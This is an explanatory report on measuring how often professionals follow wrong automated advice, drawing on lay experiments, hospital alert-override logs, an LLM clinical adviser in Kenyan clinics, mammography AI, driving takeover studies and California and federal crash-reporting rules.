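Accountability can work in the opposite direction. A crowd worker is not accountable to anyone for overruling an AI, whereas a radiologist may follow up a doubtful finding for legal reasons, as in the aneurysm study. A warning that the AI is often wrong may have no effect on someone who already doubts it but follows it for legal protection, so even the direction of the warning's effect may not carry over from lay participants to professionals.

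Long experience with a tool is hardest to imitate in a single session. The uninformed students followed more wrong labels as the first cell experiment went on, and nobody knows where that trend would lead after a year of daily use. Feedback might reverse it. Only 10 of the 74 studies Berger and colleagues re-examined had conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. Joint performance, measured against the better of the person and the AI alone, tended to be higher in those conditions than in conditions without feedback, but the evidence is tentative and no study had varied the feedback itself. Workplaces could therefore have a lower a than the laboratory if people discover mistakes quickly, or a higher one if mistakes stay hidden.

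Selection and training change who makes the decisions. Suppose 30 of 100 lay people follow every wrong recommendation and 70 follow none, so a is 0.3. If a licensing process removes 20 of the 30 followers and nobody else, a falls to 10/80, or 0.125. If the process selects for technical knowledge unrelated to following advice, a stays at 0.3. Individuals varied widely in the cell experiments, so selection could change a in practice.

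### Reweighting the sample

If researchers have measured the traits that matter, they can adjust a lay sample to resemble professionals. They divide participants into groups by trait, calculate a for each group, and average the results using each group's share among professionals:

a(professionals) = Σ a(group) × share of that group among professionals

Suppose 200 lay people take a knowledge test. The 160 low scorers have *a* = 0.5 and the 40 high scorers have *a* = 0.2, so the sample average is 0.44. If 90% of professionals would score high, the adjusted estimate for professionals is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.23.

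Each participant's weight is their group's share among professionals divided by its share in the sample. High scorers get a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and low scorers get 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. Most of the estimate therefore depends on the 40 high scorers. The effective sample size is about 49 instead of 200, using a standard formula (the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares).

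The calculation assumes that a lay person and a professional with the same test score respond to wrong advice in the same way. It also requires the sample to include every kind of professional. An ordinary sample of crowd workers includes nobody with a reactor operator's licence or ten years in a control room, so calculating a weight for such people would mean dividing by zero. A larger sample from the same platform would not help. The analyst can instead extend a trend, for example by using results from people with no experience and one year of experience to estimate results for people with ten years, but cannot tell from the data whether the trend continues that far.

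Researchers could test the method on SHEEP by weighting the students by course marks or practice scores, predicting the operators' error rates, and comparing the predictions with what the operators did. To predict correctly how often operators misidentify the state of the plant, the weighting would have to lower the students' error rate from 30% to about 6% or less, which could only happen if the strongest students made almost no errors. Park and colleagues similarly aim to build models that infer error rates in full-scope simulators from those in simplified ones.

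### Lay ratios as provisional multipliers

HRA methods already adjust HEPs for conditions such as stress, so an analyst could use the ratio from a lay experiment as another multiplier. If professionals miss 2% of faults unaided, the factor of 8 from the cell experiment gives *a* = 0.16. This estimate is crude, but much better than leaving the figure at 0.02 because nobody has tested professionals. Lay experiments are also a cheap way to try many interfaces and warnings before testing the most promising ones on licensed staff, who are scarce.

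Multiplying error rates can give impossible results when the baseline is high. In the cell experiment, the error rate was 4% without the AI and 32% with wrong advice, 8 times as high. In the eye-tracking study of breast screening, readers working alone missed 29% of the cancers that the AI missed, and 8 × 0.29 is 2.3, which is impossible for a probability. Using odds avoids this problem. The odds of an error in the cell experiment were 0.32/0.68 = 0.47 with wrong advice and 0.04/0.96 = 0.042 without the AI, a ratio of about 11. Applying that ratio to the screening readers predicts an error rate of 0.82 under wrong advice, but the observed rate was 0.61. The lay result correctly predicted an increase but overestimated its size. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but one comparison between such different tasks is weak evidence.

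The argument against using multipliers from lay participants is that their size depends heavily on the experiment. The factor of 8 is large partly because the cell task was so easy that people rarely made errors without the AI. An analyst who treats it as a constant overstates its precision, and once a provisional figure is in a safety case, there may be little pressure to replace it.

A reasonable compromise is to use lay ratios to increase an HEP but not to reduce one. An analyst with no professional data can apply a lay ratio that raises the HEP, with a wide range around it, and give it less weight as observations of professionals come in. Reducing an HEP is riskier. If a warning halves errors among crowd workers, professionals who are already wary may gain nothing from it, and the safety case would then include protection that doesn't exist. Even an increased HEP may be too low, since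 accountability or years of reliable service could make professionals follow wrong advice more often than crowd workers do. Where the consequences are severe enough for that to matter, the analyst should assume that a is 1 until someone has tested the people who will do the job.

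## What can hospital override and acceptance logs reveal?

Hospitals hold more records of trained staff using decision support on real patients than any experiment could produce. When a prescribing system warns a doctor about a drug, it usually stores the alert and what the doctor clicked. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) analysed 101,492 drug-allergy alerts from one year at a hospital in Alabama. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them, meaning they dismissed the alert and went ahead.

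The log doesn't record whether each alert was right, so nobody can tell how many of the 100,000 overrides were mistakes, even though the figure looks like an alarming error rate.

### What a log contains

A typical log entry records the alert, the patient, the time, the user's response and a reason chosen from a menu. Other hospital records show what the clinician ordered afterwards, which can differ from the response they clicked. *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial*, the plan for testing a machine-learning warning about opioid overdose, includes a separate count of clinicians who click "Accept" on an order for the antidote and then delete it without signing it.

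Overrides can mislead in the opposite way, because a physician may override an alert and still follow its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. Their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). In about 60% of overrides, the physician kept the drug but said they would take the recommended precaution. Records of later blood tests and dose changes would show how often they did.

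A log can't show whether anyone read the alert. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* distinguishes pop-ups, which the user must acknowledge, from dashboard scores, which clinicians can look at whenever they like. A dashboard may produce no response to log, and a logged response to a pop-up shows only that somebody closed it. The log also doesn't show what the clinician would have done without the advice.

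The biggest gap in these logs is cases in which no alert fired. To find them, researchers have to start from the patients. Michaels, Stanaj and colleagues, in *2024 SMFM Global Congress Abstracts*, tested new criteria for sepsis alerts during childbirth. Clinicians then reviewed the charts of women with a recorded sepsis diagnosis, looking for cases in which no alert had come before the illness. This method finds only the missed cases that somebody eventually diagnosed.

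### A thousand alerts

Suppose a system raises 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are warranted. Clinicians override 880 of them, including 30 of the warranted ones.

| | Overridden | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted alerts | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Unwarranted alerts | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

A warranted alert is correct advice, so the error rate under correct advice, r, is 30/100, or 30%. An unwarranted alert is wrong advice, so the error rate under wrong advice, a, is 50/900, or 5.6%. The override rate of 88% is not close to either. Only 30 of the 880 overrides (3.4%) are mistakes, which might reassure the hospital, but those 30 are 30% of the warranted alerts.

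Clinicians who dismissed 88% of alerts at random, without reading any, would have the same override rate. But they would override 88 of the 100 warranted alerts, so r would be 88%. The override rate can also change while clinicians behave the same way. If half of the alerts were warranted, clinicians with the original a and r would override 62% of all alerts.

The table also leaves out cases in which the system raised no alert. If it failed to raise 50 other warranted alerts, and clinicians missed the problem in 40 of those cases, a rises from 5.6% to 90/950, or 9.5%.

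### Were the overrides appropriate?

To fill in such a table, someone has to decide which alerts were warranted. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts, in which prescribers overrode between 46% and 96% of the alerts. Reviewers in these studies, usually pharmacists or physicians, compared the patient's chart and the prescriber's stated reason with criteria they had drawn from guidelines. They judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

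*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* is a typical example. A researcher extracted the details of 300 overridden warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys, an attending physician reviewed each case, and a third reviewer settled disagreements. The reviewers' agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, was 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Poly and colleagues reported that only 29.4% of the overrides were appropriate.

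Kappa, a measure of agreement between reviewers, was at least 0.79 in every study that reported it. Reviewers within each of these studies therefore applied the same criteria consistently, but different teams chose different criteria. In two intensive-care studies that both began in mid-2016, reviewers judged 0% of overridden drug-interaction alerts appropriate in one and 82% in the other. A figure taken from one such study depends largely on the criteria its team chose.

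Some evidence suggests that overrides judged inappropriate are more dangerous. In one of the reviewed studies, patients suffered 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. This sixfold difference is persuasive as long as the reviewers did not know which patients had been harmed. The higher rate also implies that roughly five in six inappropriate overrides harmed nobody, so an analyst who counted only injuries would miss most of the errors.

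Most of these reviews examined only overrides, so they give the equivalent of the 3.4% in the example but neither of the two error rates. Sometimes the log can still supply a bound on one of those rates. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in primary care, of which clinicians accepted 40%. Reviewers judged 158 of 496 sampled overrides inappropriate because they exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. If that sample were typical, about 4,750 of the roughly 14,900 overrides were mistakes. If all 9,940 accepted alerts were warranted, r would be 4,750/(4,750 + 9,940), or 32%, and it would be higher if some were not. However, the sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and they may have been less careful than their colleagues.

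*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* has the better design because reviewers examined both 200 alerts that physicians had overridden and 182 that they had not. The reviewers found only 28 of the 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers had picked 20 drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so this rate doesn't describe the system's alerts in general.

Sampling equal numbers of overrides and acceptances distorts the estimates of r and a unless the results are weighted. Suppose a reviewer of the 1,000 alerts draws 100 overrides and 100 acceptances. About 3 of the overrides and 58 of the acceptances will be warranted alerts. Without weighting, r comes out at about 5% and a at about 30%, so each estimate is close to the other's true value. To restore the true proportions, the analyst has to multiply the override counts by 8.8 and the acceptance counts by 1.2.

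Some alerts should not count as opportunities. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a prompt about hospital admission that fires by accident when an outpatient clinician opens the record. Dismissing it takes no vigilance, so counting thousands of such dismissals would make *a* look much lower than it is for plausible advice.

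### Reflex clicking

*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) argues that developers should train clinical AI on overrides as expert preferences, since each one comes from a clinician who has weighed a recommendation and chosen otherwise. The Alabama data suggest that many clinicians override alerts without weighing them. In 70% of the alerts, the patient had already received the drug, which is often a good reason to continue it, yet prescribers overrode 98.9% of those alerts and 98.8% of the rest. They also overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions. Physicians told Masud and colleagues that they often see these alerts coming and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default, so an appropriateness review that relied on those reasons would be worthless.

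Overriding does not have to look like this. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes made certain painkillers riskier. Clinicians overrode 60% of the warnings for patients who had taken such painkillers before and only 4% of the others. The rate also ran from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. People who click without reading would not produce those differences, so an analyst can use a log to check for reflex clicking even when nobody has judged the alerts. (If nearly all the alerts are irrelevant, careful clinicians will also override nearly all of them, so a flat pattern is only a warning sign.)

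The number of alerts also seems to matter. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites work by Ancker and colleagues in which clinicians paid less attention to each alert as the number per visit rose. It also describes a medical centre whose system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them insignificant on later review. An error rate measured there will no longer apply after the hospital removes most of the alerts, and it may gradually change as new staff get used to the system, so analysts should calculate it separately for each month.

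Watching people work can fill some of the gaps in logs. An observer can see whether someone stops to read an alert, though people may read more carefully while someone is watching. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) observed prescribers on three English cardiology wards and interviewed them afterwards. The prescribers overrode 69% of 199 alerts.

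### Sepsis warnings and decisions already made

Machine-learning alerts pose a further difficulty because a model can learn from the actions of the clinicians it is supposed to warn. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) discusses a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a maker of hospital record systems. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. That fell to 53% when researchers restricted it to data from before anyone ordered a blood culture, because the model had partly learned to pick up signs that a doctor was already worried.

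Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a culture. The alert then fires, and the doctor prescribes the antibiotics they had already planned to give. The log will show an accepted alert, even though the alert didn't change the treatment. Clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) rarely learned anything new from sepsis alerts. At one health system in 2023, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic alerts. We can learn little about error from that figure, because a nurse can treat a patient promptly without acknowledging the alert.

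### A language-model adviser in Kenya

The most useful deployment data on language-model advice come from 16 Penda Health clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians, could click a button to send their notes to GPT-4o and get advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that officers did this in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations over three months in 2024. Physicians then compared the notes from before and after the advice in a random sample of 1,469 consultations.

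They found harmful recommendations in 115 cases. The clinician appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 cases, partly in 42 and not at all in 48. That puts *a* at 22% if only full adoption counts as an error and 58% if partial adoption counts too. In another 362 cases, clinicians kept to a risky plan although the AI had given them helpful guidance. Dividing 362 by the 1,354 cases without harmful advice gives a rough *r* of 27%.

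These rates come from real professionals treating real patients, which almost no other source offers. They describe what clinicians wrote down, and follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice. The physicians' ratings were also partly subjective, since one reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 cases rated as major safety concerns.

The 58% counts clinicians as adopting harmful advice even if they only kept to their own plan, so it doesn't measure how often the AI persuaded them. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what clinicians were already thinking when they asked for advice. An audit of the major cases found that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. An error the clinician had already made still counts towards a, but a second clinician might catch it, whereas a warning about overreliance on AI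 would do little to prevent it.

A later version ran automatically. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, says clinicians must view a red alert before continuing but need not open a yellow one. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of family physicians reviewed the advice behind 1,000 red alerts and rated it unsafe or inappropriate in only 42 cases. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of the clinicians' 1,000 responses unjustified.

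At most 232 of the unjustified responses were outright refusals and at most 195 were full acceptances, so clinicians partly followed the advice in at least 289. Counting partial adherence as acceptance would have hidden all of these partial responses. The overall adherence figures also provide almost no information about a, which depends on what clinicians did in the 42 unsafe cases.

### Recording the first opinion

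Hospitals can remove much of this ambiguity by having clinicians record their own judgment before they see the advice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose whether to use an AI viewer. The viewer's "safety net" appeared only after a radiologist had judged a mammogram unsuspicious and the AI had rated it highly suspicious. It then marked the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

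For each of 260,739 women, at least one radiologist used the viewer. The AI rated 3,959 of the women's examinations highly suspicious but displayed an alert for only 2,233, presumably because the radiologists had already flagged most of the others. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the displayed alerts, or 48%. If the AI had shown its rating from the start, the other 1,726 examinations would probably have been logged as acceptances too, raising the rate to 71%.

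The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. If none of the women whose alerts radiologists rejected had cancer, the other 2,029 alerts were all false alarms, and radiologists accepted 873 of them. So a is about 43% for false alarms where the radiologist's first judgement was right. But accepting an alert only sent the case to a conference of radiologists, which recalled 337 of those 873 women for tests, so a is about 17% for the screening process as a whole. The error rate under correct alerts is unknown, because women whose alerts were rejected would not normally have the tests that could reveal a cancer.

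### Hiding the advice

Hospitals can also find out what clinicians would have done without the advice by generating it but not showing it to them. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines silent evaluation as testing a model in its intended clinical setting without affecting care. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) describes British hospitals that ran a chest X-ray system without showing clinicians its output and used the findings to prepare the system's safety case.

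Silent running shows how often the advice would be wrong, including when the system should have raised an alert and did not. It also provides the unaided error rate on those same cases. It can't measure a, since nobody sees the advice. Practice varies a great deal, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) quotes the review's lead researchers, who are concerned about the lack of guidance.

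The German study shows what a hospital can learn by hiding the advice from some clinicians after launch. The software tagged mammograms that it considered clearly normal, but only radiologists using the AI viewer saw the tags. Radiologists found 25 cancers in 107,164 examinations with a hidden tag, or 0.23 per 1,000. Where at least one radiologist used the viewer, they found 20 in 154,891 tagged examinations, or 0.13 per 1,000. If the AI missed cancers equally often in both groups, radiologists with the viewer caught its misses at only 0.55 times the rate of those without it. So if unaided radiologists would catch 60% of these cancers, those with the viewer would catch about 33%, and a, the share missed, would be 67% instead of 40%.

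The 90% interval for that ratio is wide, from about 0.34 to 0.91. Radiologists also chose which examinations to read with the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The eye-tracking study of British breast-screening readers gives the same ratio (39% sensitivity with the AI against 71% without it). The exact match is luck, but it is encouraging that two such different sources agree in direction. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that the AI raised cancer detection overall by 17.6%, so neither result makes using it a bad idea.

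Randomising who sees the advice would remove the doubt about self-selection. The later Kenyan study did this, giving the AI to 52 clinical officers and withholding it from 51. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the AI and 2.0% of the others, and the adjusted difference could be due to chance. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports a trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had machine-learning alerts, compared with about 60% under standard care.

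Such averages combine cases with good and bad advice. To separate them, the system must also generate advice for the control group and store it without showing it to clinicians. The analyst can then take the cases where the advice was wrong and compare the error rate when clinicians saw it (a) with the rate when they did not. The Kenyan trial switched the AI off for its control group, so someone would have to run the model on those clinicians' notes afterwards.

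A hospital that plans to give every ward the system can introduce it to wards in random order, a month or two apart. Comparing wards that have started with those still waiting helps separate the effect of the AI from other changes, such as a winter surge in infections, which a simple before-and-after comparison can't do. The hospital can also see whether staff in the first wards check less carefully after months of use. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (2026) notes that evidence from prospective designs like these is still scarce for sepsis models.

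### Getting hold of the logs

Researchers who work at a hospital, as Masud and colleagues did, can use its records with approval from its ethics board. Outsiders depend on what others release. The Kenyan trial's team, for example, plans to deposit the de-identified notes, the AI's responses and the reviewers' scores for 2,000 cases within a year of publication. Researchers can apply for earlier access, though the review may take two months, and the team can't share the full health records because of privacy rules.

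Outsiders can also rent a demonstration copy of the clinic software for a US$700 set-up fee and up to US$500 a month. An analyst can use it to test how often the AI is wrong on chosen cases, but only the logs contain the clinicians' responses. Anyone negotiating for the logs should ask for the model version on every entry, because an update can change how often the advice is wrong without leaving any other trace.

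## What do driving takeover studies and disengagement reports record?

Driving provides two kinds of data on people who supervise automation. In takeover experiments, researchers make the automation fail and time the driver's response. On public roads, regulators collect reports of test drivers taking control and of crashes that happened with automation switched on. The experiments can give a human error probability (HEP), but only if researchers publish more than the average response time. The road records are harder to use because calculating an error rate requires counts of both successful interventions and crashes, and the records mostly cover only one or the other.

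The Society of Automotive Engineers defines levels of automation that differ in what the driver must do. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the system asks. At Level 4 and above, the car does not need anyone ready to take over.

### The takeover experiment

*Highly automated driving* describes a typical experiment. Participants sat in a simulated Level 3 car that kept its lane, managed its speed and coped with other vehicles overtaking it. They could read a text on a side screen while it drove. When the car met a situation it could not handle, it showed an alert and played an audio prompt. The driver then had eight seconds to press a pedal, turn the wheel or push a button. An experimenter can calculate an HEP by dividing the number of times drivers failed to respond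 within eight seconds by the number of alerts.

Most researchers instead report takeover time, which usually runs from the request, or from the hazard if there is no request, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Some researchers count any touch of the controls, while others require the wheel to turn by two degrees or the brake pedal to move by 10%. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, warns that researchers also use the terms inconsistently. For example, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* uses "takeover time" for the interval between the driver taking over and the collision, so a longer time is better, whereas under the usual definition it is worse.

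Experimenters can also leave out the takeover request to simulate a silent failure, in which the automation misses a hazard and keeps driving without warning. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Liu and He (2026) tested 48 people in a simulator to see whether information projected into the driver's view would help them cope with such failures. Their analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by making drivers more aware of the situation. Liu and He note that researchers have studied silent failures much less than takeover requests.

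### What the meta-analyses found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies supplied 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

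When researchers compared a long time budget with a short one in the same study, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average to take control with the long one. When they have time, people check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they take the wheel, so a slow response isn't necessarily a poor one.

Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time, compared with 0.29 seconds for a hands-free visual task. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over than the first. Takeover requests that used sound or vibration worked better than purely visual ones, which drivers may overlook. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

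Comparing takeover times across studies can be misleading. Within studies, drivers took over 0.58 seconds faster with a takeover request than without one. Across all 520 average takeover times in the meta-analysis, however, drivers were slower with a request (2.75 seconds) than without one (2.40 seconds), probably because most experiments without requests tested Level 2 systems, whose drivers were already watching the road. Only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions without a request, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about silent failures.

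A newer review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, also finds that alerts shorten takeover time, by an estimated 64.7%. It associates heavier traffic with shorter times, whereas traffic added about half a second in the comparisons by Zhang and colleagues. Even the direction of an effect can depend on which studies reviewers include and how else those studies differ.

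Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Researchers have since done more studies on roads, including *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026). Naturalistic recordings show people on ordinary journeys, with their usual distractions and no experimenter testing them. But because researchers don't stage the failures, an analyst has to decide afterwards which takeovers were necessary and which hazards the driver missed.

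### From seconds to an error probability

If a driver fails by responding too late, then

HEP = P(response time > time available)

The Halden researchers applied the same rule when they counted a crew as failing if it took more than 25 minutes to isolate a leaking steam generator. To apply it, an analyst needs the whole distribution of response times, especially the slow end.

Most response times are fairly short and a few are much longer, so analysts often describe them with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Suppose the median response time is 2.5 seconds, drivers have 7 seconds to respond, and the standard deviation of the logarithm (the log-standard deviation) is 0.5. The limit is then ln(7/2.5)/0.5 = 2.06 standard deviations above the median, and about 2% of drivers respond too late. With a log-standard deviation of 0.4, the limit is 2.57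 standard deviations above the median, and about 0.5% respond too late.

| Log-standard deviation | Mean response | Miss a 7-second limit | Miss a 10-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.7 s | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 2.8 s | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.6 | 3.0 s | 4.3% | 1.0% |

The means in the table differ by about a quarter of a second, which a study of 20 drivers could easily miss. But the failure rates differ by a factor of more than 8 at 7 seconds and almost 40 at 10 seconds. An analyst who knows only that drivers take 2.8 seconds on average therefore knows very little about how often they are too late.

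Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence about which row is realistic. In the 14 studies that reported both figures, the mean takeover time was about 1.123 times the median. In a lognormal distribution, that ratio implies a log-standard deviation of √(2 ln 1.123), or 0.48, which gives a failure rate of about 1.6% at 7 seconds. This calculation assumes that individual drivers' times are lognormal. Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal curve fitted their data well, but those data were averages from different experiments, which don't show how drivers vary within one experiment.

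They also found that conditions with longer mean takeover times had more variable times, so the mean gives some information about the slowest responses. But they warn that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and decline to infer crash risk or a safe time budget from their results.

Some participants in these experiments never responded, and the published means leave them out. This omission can affect the HEP more than the choice of curve does. Suppose 2 drivers in 100 never respond and the other 98 follow the curve with a 0.5% failure rate. The HEP is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.005, or about 2.5%, five times the rate estimated from the published times alone.

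Practice also shortens the published takeover times. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, but a driver on the road may be facing a failure for the first time. If the median for a first takeover is 3.5 seconds instead of 2.5, and the log-standard deviation stays at 0.5, the share of drivers who fail to take over within 7 seconds rises from 2% to 8%.

An analyst can't carry a distribution from one time limit to another, either, because drivers adapt to the time they have. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found mean times of 3.04 seconds with a 7-second budget and 2.05 seconds with a 4-second budget. If the analyst took the times from the 7-second experiments and asked how many drivers would miss a 4-second limit, the answer would be about 21%. The times from the 4-second experiments give about 6%. (Both figures use a log-standard deviation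 of 0.5.)

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* mistakenly treats a mean as a threshold when it describes 2.72 seconds as the minimum time that drivers are generally thought to need. If takeover times have a median of 2.5 seconds and a log-standard deviation of 0.5, about 43% of drivers would take longer than 2.72 seconds. The paper's tests of two real cars don't depend on this threshold. When the cars drifted out of their lanes, they issued a takeover request only about half a second beforehand. Almost any driver who waited for the request would be too late, so the HEP for that task is close to 1 and the fault lies with the car.

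### Quick but wrong

A driver who grabs the wheel in two seconds and swerves into the next lane has met the time limit. Zhang and colleagues point to several studies in which people under high workload or with little time responded fast but dangerously, with severe braking or steering. The full error probability therefore has two parts:

HEP = P(late) + P(in time) × P(wrong response, given in time)

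If 2% of drivers take over too late and 5% of the others do the wrong thing, the human error probability (HEP) is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.9%. Counting only the late takeovers would leave out most of the errors.

Researchers rate the quality of a takeover by how hard the driver brakes or steers and how close the car comes to a collision. These measures are scales, like the concern ratings in the Ohio State nursing study, so an analyst has to choose a threshold before counting errors. The threshold needs to reflect harm, because hard braking can be the correct response to a stopped lorry.

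### What California counted as a disengagement

Companies that test self-driving cars often put a trained person in the driver's seat. For about a decade, California required these companies to report each year how often that person took over. *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California*, an announcement from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, gives the final year of data, which runs from December 2024 to November 2025 and covers more than 9 million test miles.

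*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode after the technology failed, or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. Each company had to judge when safety required this. The DMV later described the same rule more broadly, as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, so companies could easily have interpreted it differently too.

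Companies also had reasons to read the reporting rule narrowly and test on easy roads, because people used miles per disengagement to rank them. A careful company that told its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt would have looked worse because it would have reported more disengagements.

Even with a perfect definition, miles per disengagement would not be a human error rate. In a necessary disengagement, the driver correctly noticed a problem and took over. The count leaves out the driver's errors, which are the problems the driver failed to notice.

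Suppose a company's cars make 100 dangerous mistakes in a million miles. Its drivers catch 90 of them and also take over unnecessarily 400 times. That makes 490 disengagements, or one every 2,041 miles, and the drivers' error rate when the car is wrong is 10%. If less attentive drivers catch only 60 of the mistakes and still take over unnecessarily 400 times, there are 460 disengagements, or one every 2,174 miles. The company's published disengagement rate improves slightly, although its drivers miss four times as many mistakes.

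### What California's rules require now

California adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* instead requires companies to report each time a test driver took over because a system failure prevented the car from driving reliably. Each monthly report must give the time, place and cause. Companies must include a failure even if a simulation predicted it would have ended harmlessly. They must also report each month how many miles their cars drove in autonomous mode. Both duties start 120 days after the regulations take effect. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen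 Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists hard braking and stranded vehicles among the other new measures.

The new reports should show more accurately how often the cars fail, because they leave out precautionary takeovers, but they still include only failures that a driver responded to. It is also unclear whether companies will report cases where the software worked as designed but misjudged the road, because the rules define a system failure as a malfunction. Malfunctions are often easier to notice than confident misjudgements, so leaving out the misjudgements would make test drivers look more reliable than they are.

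Companies must also send the DMV their crash reports, so an analyst could compare the system failures that drivers caught with those they missed in the same fleet. Suppose drivers took over after 200 system failures, and the crash reports show 4 more in which the driver did not respond in time. The apparent error rate is 4/204, or 2%. If another 16 failures passed unnoticed and harmed nobody, the true rate is 20/220, or 9%. The comparison therefore gives a lower bound on the drivers' error rate, if the analyst can tell from the crash reports whether the system had failed and what the driver did.

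### Federal crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain automated-driving crashes since 2021. The current version of the requirement, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It covers Level 2 driver assistance and automated driving systems (Level 3 and above).

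Companies must report a crash if the automation was engaged at any point from 30 seconds beforehand until the crash ended. For cars with Level 2 driver assistance, this applies only if someone was killed or taken to hospital, an airbag went off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was hit. For automated driving systems, companies must also report crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, and many that caused only property damage. Comparing raw crash counts would therefore make automated driving systems look worse than driver assistance.

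The 30-second window groups together cases in which drivers behaved very differently. One driver may never have looked up, while another took over after 10 seconds and then steered badly. A third may have done nothing wrong before another car hit them from behind. Only the first two made an error in supervising the automation, and their errors correspond to different terms in the formula for late and wrong responses.

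The reports also have no denominator. As NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains, companies do not have to state how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. Suppose one manufacturer reports 50 crashes and another reports 10. If the first company's cars covered 500 million miles with the automation on and the second's covered 50 million, the first has half the crash rate. An analyst who obtained the mileage would then have crashes per mile, but still not errors per opportunity, because nobody records how many times the automation failed and the driver dealt with it. (Airlines are better placed, since their flight recorders also run on uneventful flights.)

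Some crashes go unreported. Manufacturers whose cars send them detailed data report crashes promptly, but the maker of a less connected car may learn of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the automation was on. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer can report more crashes because it has better data, and that the public shouldn't treat the reports as statistically representative.

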